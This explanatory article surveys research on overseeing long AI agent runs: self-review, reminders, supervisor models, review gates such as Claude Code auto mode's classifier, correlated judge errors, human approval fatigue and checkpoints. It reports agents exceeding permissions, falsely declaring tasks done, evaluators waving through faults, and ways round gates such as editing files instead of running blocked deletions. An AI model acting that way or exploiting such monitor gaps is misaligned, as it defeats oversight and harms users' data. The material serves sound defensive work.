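Suppose the old customer database puts the day first, so 03/04/2021 means 3 April, but the agent assumes the month comes first. When this gives an impossible month, such as 25, its code switches the order without reporting an error. Dates after the 12th of the month come out right, as do dates like 05/05. The code gets the other 132 dates in a year wrong, or about 36%.

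At two in the morning, the harness prompts the agent to look for mistakes and shows it the log, in which every record has converted without an error. The agent rereads its code, finds that it works as intended, and reports that the dates are correct. The mistake is in the assumption behind the code, and the log contains no evidence against it.

Now suppose the harness first picks 200 customers at random and compares their new sign-up dates with the dates in their old welcome emails, which spell out the month. About 72 don't match. The agent looks at a few mismatched pairs, such as 3 April and 4 March, and sees that it has swapped the day and the month. It corrects the code, converts the dates again and repeats the comparison.

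The test works because the emails do not depend on the agent's assumption. If the agent had written its own test, it might have checked that 03/04/2021 became 4 March, and the faulty code would have passed. But the emails would not reveal that the agent had also merged duplicate customers. To catch that, the harness would have to show the agent the original request or compare the number of customers in the two databases.

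### Self-criticism without new evidence

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that when models reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback, their accuracy often failed to improve and sometimes fell. A review can lower accuracy because the model may change correct answers to wrong ones. If a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, then fixes 5 of its wrong answers but spoils 8 of the right ones, it ends up with 77.

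Later research by Tyen and colleagues, which *The Self-Correction Illusion* summarises, found that models could repair an error when told where it was but could not find it themselves.

Agents also tend to praise their own work confidently even when a person would find it obviously mediocre, according to the engineer who ran Anthropic's design experiment. The problem was worst in design, where no test settles whether a page looks good, but agents also showed poor judgment on tasks with checkable results. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. These are one engineer's observations, with no count of how often the praise was undeserved.

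Self-criticism seems to harm newer models' performance less. Yu and colleagues tested Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own output, on three sets of agent tasks. It lowered the average success rate of Qwen3-14B from 39.2% to 34.2% and that of DeepSeek-V3 from 62.9% to 55.7%. The newer Qwen3.8-27B averaged 71.5% with Self-Refine and 71.9% without it, so the extra model calls still brought no improvement.

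### The same error as someone else's

A model may miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. To tell these apart, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in two places. In one condition, the error appeared in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, it appeared in the user's message. Tsui calls the difference in results the self-correction blind spot:

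1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

A score of 0 means that the model does equally well in both conditions, and a score of 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own reply. Fourteen open models that answer without reasoning at length averaged 0.645. These models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it.

Models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or even a negative one. Tsui attributes this to their training data. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a change of mind. In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. When Tsui retrained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those two sets, its blind spot on arithmetic word problems fell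 from 0.97 to 0.35.

Adding a single word could prompt a model to correct itself. When its own reply contained a planted error, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with its reasoning mode off. That rose to 79.3% when Tsui added "Wait" after the error, and the rate was 89.4% with reasoning mode on. The 2023 finding is therefore out of date as a general statement about what models can do, at least for planted errors in problems with definite answers.

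Models' own mistakes are harder for them to catch than planted ones. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented the same errors to them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Unlike a planted arithmetic slip, which may be easy to see, a model's own mistake often comes from a misunderstanding that persists when it rereads the work, as with the misread date format.

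*The Self-Correction Illusion* measured how much more often a model catches an error in its reasoning when the harness presents the error as coming from another source. For each of 12 combinations of model and task, the researchers used 30 problems on which the model had already failed to correct a planted false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96". They then told the model to audit its reasoning, and either left the claim only there or also repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model named the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

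Telling the model to doubt itself was much less effective than presenting the claim as a stored memory. Qwen2.5-72B identified the error in 3.3% of cases after a warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors, and in 70% when the claim appeared as a stored memory. After the ordinary audit instruction, the rate was 16.7%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, identified the error in every trial, whatever the label, though the researchers ran only 57 trials with it.

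The final answers were no more accurate because the models often worked out the right result without mentioning the mistake. During a long run, an unmentioned mistake could still stay in a file and mislead the agent later.

A harness could use this effect by showing an agent its own work as if a colleague had written it. But in the experiment, the researchers knew which claim was wrong and repeated only that one. A harness checking a thousand claims from a night's work would lack that information. The label can also do harm. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B to treat the memory as true without checking it, the share of false claims it adopted rose from 3.3% to 70%. A handoff note marked "already verified" might have a similar effect.

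### Reviews on a schedule

Few controlled tests compare reflection at fixed intervals with reflection at other times, and their runs are far shorter than a night. In the most informative test, Yu and colleagues varied only the timing of reviews as DeepSeek-V3 worked on ScienceWorld's simulated science tasks. The first row of the table gives the model's result without their system.

| When reviews took place | Tasks completed | Reviews per task | Extra model calls per task |
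|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.9% | 0 | 0 |
| When the agent asked | 73.4% | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| On a fixed schedule | 74.5% | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| On a schedule that varied with urgency | 72.3% | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| When the agent asked and on a fixed schedule | 69.0% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| When the agent asked and on a varying schedule | 76.8% | 7.1 | 9.9 |

The best arrangement used about one extra call for every four steps of work. The arrangement with the most reviews did barely better than having none, so frequent checking doesn't guarantee good results. The smaller differences mean little. The percentages are consistent with a test of 271 tasks, which would put the fixed schedule only three tasks ahead of letting the agent request reviews.

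These reviews could also return the agent and its simulated world to an earlier state. When Yu and colleagues disabled this feature and kept only the reflection, the success rate was 70.5%, just 2.6 points above the rate without reviews. An agent can recognize through reflection that it has ruined an experiment, but reflection can't restore the materials.

*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) found a similar pattern. An agent scored 55.8 without reflection, 55.2 with it, and 56.4 when it reflected only at the most critical steps. Two settings with more frequent reflection scored 53.7 and 52.1. The gain from selective reflection is too small to rely on, but the results don't support reflecting as often as possible. The researchers suggest that reflection can disrupt a line of reasoning as well as correct it.

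Agents can also overuse lessons from a failed attempt. *VRL-Bench* (2026) had agents write a reflection after each failure and varied how often the next attempt included it. The early advantage of seeing the reflections could disappear over further attempts, and showing them every time did not always give the highest success rate. A mistaken diagnosis could explain this, since an agent that reads it before every attempt may never try the right approach.

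A harness that reacts to every error will often interrupt an agent that was about to fix the problem. In the runs Duan and colleagues studied, agents that recovered without help typically took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. On desktop tasks that gave all three models trouble, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%, so the case for waiting gets stronger as models improve. Waiting makes sense for a mistyped search, but not for a command that deletes records.

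Duan and colleagues also built a tool that predicts from an agent's last few steps whether it will recover. For Sonnet 4.5, the tool identified 64% of the errors that the agent would leave uncorrected, and about 72% of its warnings were right. They did not test whether stepping in after a warning improved the outcome.

### Reminders of the goal

A reminder takes less work than a full review because the harness only has to repeat something the agent already knows. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a coding agent whose developers added reminders because instructions given at the start of a session lost their effect. For example, agents told to finish every task before stopping would declare success with half the list undone. The developers tied reminders to particular events because they thought the model would ignore a reminder that appeared at every step.

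*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that reminders help. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed an agent's work, kept notes and decided at every step whether to insert a reminder. On 85 command-line tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9%. When Opus 4.6 was also the agent, its rate rose from 43.5% to 45.9%, a gain of two tasks. Some of Sonnet's larger gain may therefore have come from a stronger model's help.

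The reminders were most useful just before an action with consequences. In a simulated airline conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed an ordinary membership. The agent accepted the claim and paid compensation when it had no reminders, but relied on the records when it had them.

This service is expensive because it adds at least one call to a leading model at every step. Letting Opus stay silent also mattered less than might be expected from the warning about noise. Across 278 customer service tasks, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 61.2% when Opus could choose to say nothing and 61.5% when it had to insert a reminder every time. Those conversations were much shorter than an overnight run, in which constant reminders might lose their effect.

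Reminders work less well when the agent remembers the rule and breaks it anyway. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), a small model checked each reply in the first five turns and flagged any rule the main model had clearly broken. Average adherence scores rose from 2.42 to 2.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but stayed at about 3.4 for a Qwen model. The monitoring did not close the gap between recalling a rule and following it.

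The effect of a reminder may also be brief. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* measured how well models kept to an assigned character in simulated conversations. Their scores fell by an average of 4.8 points in intervals without a reminder and 0.6 points in intervals with one. The first interval never had a reminder, so part of this difference may come from a drop that happens early in any conversation. Five reminders also slowed the overall decline only slightly more than three did.

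### A supervisor trained to step in

In October 2026, Shen and colleagues published a different approach to goal drift. They left the working agent unchanged and trained a second model to supervise it. After each action, the supervisor reads the question and the agent's history, then decides in about 0.3 seconds whether the next action matters enough to step in. If so, it reasons for about 30 seconds and writes a note of one to three sentences, which might give an exact search to run. The agent sees the note only for its next action.

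To train the supervisor, Shen and colleagues picked a point in an earlier run, had the supervisor write four different notes, and let the agent continue twice from each. They compared the final answers with those from runs that continued without a note. From these comparisons, the supervisor learned to write notes that improved the answer and to step in where a note made the most difference.

An agent reviewing its own work judges reasoning that it produced, and it doesn't learn from the review whether its past criticisms helped. The supervisor reads the work as an outsider and was rewarded in training for criticism that led to better answers. Training accounted for most of the improvement. On seven sets of search questions, an untrained supervisor raised the agent's average score from 42.7 to 44.5, while the trained one raised it to 49.4 with fewer than one note per task.

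The timing of supervision also mattered. Shen and colleagues used the same supervising model, trained the same way for each job, to write a plan before the work or check the answer at the end. Planning raised the score by about 3.2 points and the final check by 2.2, compared with 6.7 for stepping in during the run. Unlike the agents in Yu's experiment, this one benefited from frequent notes, gaining 17.1 points at the highest frequency. But in a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that reviewed every handoff lowered the score by 7.1 points and increased the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1.

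Developers can also train the working agent itself. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) trained a small model on examples of recovery that had been shown to work. On one set of long tasks, the model scored 17.5%, compared with 6.8% for a model of the same size that relied on written self-criticism. As with the supervisor, the improvement came from practice with known outcomes rather than from an instruction to reflect.

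The supervisor is far from able to guard a database. Shen and colleagues tested it on small models that answered search questions in about six turns, where a mistake wasted a search but destroyed nothing. Its quick judgment also covers only whether the next action will strongly affect the final result, not whether the agent has left its goal. If training rewarded it only for getting every customer record into the new database, it might ignore an agent that was also rewriting addresses. Engineers would need to train it on practice migrations and also penalise changes the user had not requested.

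## Review gates: approval by another model or a person

A review gate can stop an agent's work, whereas a supervisor that sends notes can only advise the agent. The gate's designer has to choose what it blocks, who reviews, what the reviewer sees and what happens after a refusal. For the customer records, a gate might block every command that deletes data and send each one to the programmer with the number of records it would remove. If she refused, the agent could carry on with the other tables.

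### How one gate works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without approval, but most other actions, including system commands and requests to websites, go to the classifier.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action. It also removes tool results, because a web page might contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it had this text. But without it, if the agent deletes a job by name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

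After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, the run ends. A single false alarm during the night therefore makes the agent retry but doesn't end the run.

Review has two stages. A quick first check flags anything doubtful, and the classifier then reasons at length about the flagged actions only. The first check alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The two stages together flagged 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. In 10,000 harmless tool calls, the second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to about 40.

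The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

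*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a considerably higher miss rate. An important reason was that auto mode does not review edits to project files. An agent that cannot run a deletion command may be able to get the same result by editing a file, so a gate has to cover every way of causing the harm it is meant to prevent.

### A gate between stages of work

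Anthropic's harness for building applications had a gate at the end of each stage of work. A planner agent turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, leaving out technical details because a mistake in them would have spread into everything built on them. A generator agent then built one feature at a time, and an evaluator agent reviewed each feature.

Before the generator wrote any code for a feature, it proposed what it would build and how to check the result. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. The stage that covered the level editor of a game-making program had 27 criteria. Agreeing on the criteria in advance kept the generator from redefining success to fit what it had built.

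The evaluator then opened the running application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and checked the database behind it. It graded the work on qualities such as functionality and visual design. If any grade fell below a fixed minimum, the stage failed and the generator received a list of faults.

At first the evaluator was a poor reviewer. It found real faults, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in parts of the application that it had not explored thoroughly.

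The engineer asked both this harness and a single agent to build a program for making retro video games. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The harness's version was playable but cost more than 20 times as much. This was only one comparison, and the planner had expanded the job to 16 features, so the result does not show how much of the improvement or the cost came from the evaluator.

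When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the stages and had the evaluator review the application only at the end. The new model could plan and build for more than two hours without losing coherence. The evaluator had become "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the model did reliably alone, but it still helped with harder work. In a music program that took about four hours and cost about $124 to build, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

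A gate is therefore more useful when the task is near the limit of what the model can do. But the engineer judged this by the quality of the finished applications, so it is not evidence that deletions by a stronger model need no gate.

### Whether the reviewer should see the history

The simplest reviewer is the same model in the same conversation, and it tends to be lenient. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions, either in the conversation where the action had just taken place or in a new conversation where a user presented it. The models often rated the same action more favorably in the original conversation. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed malicious instructions hidden in a project's files.

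The bias was strongest for bad work, which makes it harder for a reviewer to separate good code from bad. In a fresh conversation, a working code change received a higher rating than a faulty one about 99% of the time. That fell to 89–92% when the model rated its own change in the original conversation.

Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference. Extra reasoning didn't consistently help. The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when the model reviewed somebody else's work, even in the original format. A developer who tests a reviewer on other people's code may therefore overestimate how strictly it will review its own. Khullar and colleagues did not test long runs, in which an agent would have a much longer history.

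A model does not necessarily find more errors when it reviews work in a fresh conversation. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model look for them under four conditions.

| What the reviewer had | Planted errors found | Reported errors that were real |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.3% | 26.2% |
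| The full history and its own first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| A fresh session with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| A fresh session with only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% |

On a score that combines both columns, the reviewer with only the finished work did significantly better than the one reviewing for a second time in the same session, but not significantly better than a single review with the full history. Song originally reported an advantage over all three alternatives, but withdrew part of that claim after finding that the records of one run could not be verified. Every reviewer found less than a third of the errors.

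The two studies are compatible, since a reviewer can become less lenient without becoming better at noticing faults. A reviewer without the history also cannot know about a standing rule. If the agent proposes to delete 900 inactive accounts, the command may look sensible to a model that has never seen "delete nothing until I confirm". Song's experiment did not test this, because a reader could find most of the planted errors in the work itself. Auto mode's arrangement is more suitable for a gate on actions, because the reviewer sees the user's words and the proposed action but not the agent's reasons for it.

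### How well models tell sound work from faulty work

Even an unbiased reviewer needs some way to recognise a mistake. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested models on errors like the misread date format, in which an agent builds on a false assumption. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request.

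Seven of the reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. No reviewer's rejection rate for wrong code was more than 15 percentage points above its rejection rate for correct code. A reviewer that rejected half the correct code would therefore have caught at most 65% of the wrong code.

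These results apply to reviewers with the same information as those in the experiment. A reviewer that could also see the old welcome emails would have a better chance of catching the date error.

A reviewer that can run tests may not run useful ones. In an exploratory experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs and was allowed to run them. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of these it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. An engineer could prevent this by having the harness run the tests on the submitted work and give the reviewer the results.

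*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of model reviewers. The researchers tested them on proposed code changes with known bugs. Human reviewers had caught half the bugs before accepting the change, and the other half were found only afterwards. Claude Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second in its top five comments. The second figure is more useful because people had already missed those bugs. Human and model reviewers together would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs. Performance fell by up to 25.5% when the researchers applied the same agent to their own internal code.

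### Shared blind spots

Code review by a model from a different company can break more programs than it fixes. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's code and let the reviewer change it. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failing programs and broke 5 working ones, while GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's and broke 13.

GPT-5.5 also fixed 21 of its own failures and broke 6 of its successes, which is nearly as good as Claude's result when it reviewed GPT-5.5's work. The reviewer's ability relative to the writer's may therefore matter more than whether they are different models. The evidence is not firm, because the direct comparison between the two mixed pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A gate that can only approve or refuse would not have broken the working programs, though it might have rejected them.

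Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. If two such judges each erred independently in 8% of cases, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. These models shared errors at 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent, so both would be wrong in about 5% of cases.

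Hossain and his colleagues convert this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The correlation among the three models was 0.56, so together they provided about as much independent information as 1.4 judges. The panel's majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge alone.

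A larger panel of models also makes correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 people on 51 of 1,000 questions. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

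A reviewer is especially likely to miss an error that it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they agree with it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, so stronger reviewers may be more accurate but less independent.

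If the agent and three reviewers all read 03/04/2021 as 4 March, their four approvals are little better than one. Comparing the new records with the welcome emails is a better check because the emails do not depend on how any model reads the date. A simple program that counts the customers in both databases would also reveal the merged duplicates without relying on a model's judgment.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

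A gate can also fail because each reviewer considers only its own part of the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders.

In the first task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The program's results therefore showed which goal the agents had put first.

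The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs from teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for programs from that model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. In the second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company could not have predicted a team's behavior by testing the model alone or by testing the team on another task.

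Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, teams tested the complete program less often, so they found fewer of the harmful results. When they found one, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents explained the harm away or treated it as another agent's job.

The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the models. After the researchers adjusted for whether a run had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the advantage fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. A model labelled these behaviours after seeing each run's final result, which may have influenced the labels. In the news task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

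Review gates did not reliably help. In these versions of the team, each coder had to revise its part until a reviewer approved it. The researchers tried separate reviewers, peer review among the coders, and review by the manager. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. One likely reason for the failures is that a reviewer who sees one part of a program at a time has much the same narrow view as the coder who wrote it.

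In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. It nearly closed the gap on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

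The two measures seem to work differently. The safety lead made the team more likely to test the whole program and act on the results. The specification had no such effect and probably made the agents more cautious in general. A similar role improved the ethics of business proposals written by teams of Claude Opus 4.1. All five models in the study came from Anthropic, so it is unclear whether the remedy would work as well with other developers' models. In a team moving the customer records, the equivalent of a safety lead would be one agent that compares the finished database with the user's request and can correct any table, whichever agent copied it.

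### Approval fatigue

A human reviewer does not share all of a model's blind spots but has limited attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

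To test whether people notice harmful commands when asked for approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

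The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers who got through that many prompts may have clicked faster from the beginning, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. People may also take more care with their own projects than the testers did in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product with the automated gate. Even with these objections, the gap is too large for manual approval to look like a strong safeguard.

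Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. Having the testers review what it let through would hardly have helped, since they caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80, the users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not give users enough information to judge the action. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

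Similar changes occur over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and their average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval rates for code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period. The agents may have written better code by the end, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. But reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, which suggests that they were checking less carefully.

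A gate that relies on constant approval thus brings fatigue back into the system, because the reviewer tires even though the agent does not. It also uses human attention badly, since detecting a rare dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones is the kind of task in which the vigilance decrement appears. The agent can keep producing requests for as long as the person can tolerate answering them.

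People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Plans may need changing more often than commands, so attention may not explain all of the difference. Plans are still worth reviewing, because the programmer can read "merge duplicate customers" before the agent has merged any.

### From approving to interrupting

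People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

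Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That would be a sensible use of attention. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But the change in settings could explain part of the rise, because someone who approves each action can refuse it at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

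Interrupting works only while someone is watching. The median turn in the study lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions with auto mode as under the previous default, which gives users more reason to look away. The programmer cannot interrupt an overnight run while she is asleep, so such runs need a gate that stops the work without relying on a person to notice the problem first.

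### Where to put the gate

A company could have a person approve every action, approve only the irreversible ones, or review a sample afterward. Requiring approval for every action may not be the safest option. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending that person more actions can eventually let more dangerous ones through. This result comes from a model using real scored actions, not from an experiment on people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests the same.

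Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions overnight, and 16 of them are irreversible. That is 0.8%, the share Anthropic estimated for about a million tool calls by its customers' agents. If the programmer has to approve every action, nearly all the requests will come after her fiftieth, when the testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands. If she has to approve only the irreversible actions, all 16 requests will come in the early period, when the testers caught about 17%. That is still poor, and this illustration combines figures from different settings. She would probably do better if each request stated its effect, such as "permanently delete 900 customers", instead of showing only a command.

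Sampling is suited to frequent errors that someone can reverse, such as the misread dates. If 36% of the dates are wrong and the programmer compares ten random records with the welcome emails, she has about a 99% chance of finding at least one error. A gate on irreversible actions would not catch these errors, because the agent can convert the dates again as long as the old records exist. Prior approval is better suited to rare errors that nobody can reverse. If the agent makes a single wrongful deletion among its 2,000 actions, a random sample of 100 has only a 5% chance of including it, and the programmer would find it too late.

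An organisation can also move from prior approval to sampling as an AI builds a track record. Suppose an AI prescribes acne creams. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it is issued. Doctors then review the decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

The early stages include too few cases to rule out rare serious errors. If a doctor finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 cases with no serious errors, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Both figures hold only if the doctor notices every serious error, which becomes less likely if the doctor comes to expect the AI to be right.

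Later, the chance of catching an error depends on the size of the weekly sample. If the AI makes a serious error in 1% of cases and doctors check 20 a week, they have an 18% chance of seeing at least one in a given week and an 87% chance over ten weeks. Some patients would have used the wrong treatment by then. That might be acceptable for an acne cream, but not for a drug with dangerous side effects.

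Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends a similar progression for office work. People first review everything, then give the agent more freedom on each type of task after repeated successes. Some teams also limit how much work agents do in a day so people can review it properly. Anthropic advises retesting tasks when the model changes, because the earlier successes were the previous model's. Although Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

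### Human oversight under Article 14

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. An agent that moves customer records would usually fall outside the high-risk categories.

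The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows some exemptions for policing and border control.

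Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The article calls for effective oversight, so a company needs to know whether its reviewers catch errors, which it cannot learn from a log of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers miss, rotating people between tasks, and keeping anyone who benefits from an approval out of the decision. Anthropic's study demonstrated a safe way to plant an error by changing only the text that the testers saw, so that no dangerous command could run. The programmer's company could similarly show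 her a fake request to delete 900 customers, and have someone else take over the reviews if she approves it.

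## Checkpoints and how often to stop

When a reviewer finds a mistake, someone has to repair it. Suppose the programmer discovers at six in the morning that, since about two, the agent has been merging the records of different customers who share a name. She could separate them one by one, or restore the database to its state at two. Restoring it requires a checkpoint, and how much good work she loses depends on when the harness saved it.

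### What a checkpoint saves

An agent's state includes its files, its running programs and the text in the model's context. *Belayer* (2026), a system for training agents, restores all three to the same moment. If a harness restored only the files, the model's context would still list merges that no longer exist. Restoring only the context would leave the merges in the database, and the agent would have no record of making them.

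*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the context and the files together each time the model makes a decision. An agent that judges that it is stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint from a list and write a note about what it learned. The software then undoes all later file changes, removes the abandoned work from the context and adds the note, so that the agent is less likely to repeat the mistake.

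In one of their tests, an agent had to repair an astronomy program and catalogue some image files, six of which were damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. It ran the cataloguing tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. When the agent carried on, it made new damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals. When it restarted from the beginning after each failure, it recovered the files but lost its repairs, and it failed 26 times. With checkpoints, it went back to the moment before the cataloguing, kept its repairs and finished the job.

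Everyday tools may save much less. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code creates a checkpoint at each user message and tracks only changes made with its own file-editing tools, not files changed by system commands or most edits by helper agents. An agent that worked all night from one message would therefore have one checkpoint, from before it started, which would not cover a database it had changed through commands.

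### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring the agent's own files doesn't recall an email it sent to a customer or return money it paid to a supplier, because the record of each action is on someone else's computer. A deletion is reversible only if a copy survives. AgentRewind can restore a file deleted from the agent's working folder, but not a record deleted from a remote database.

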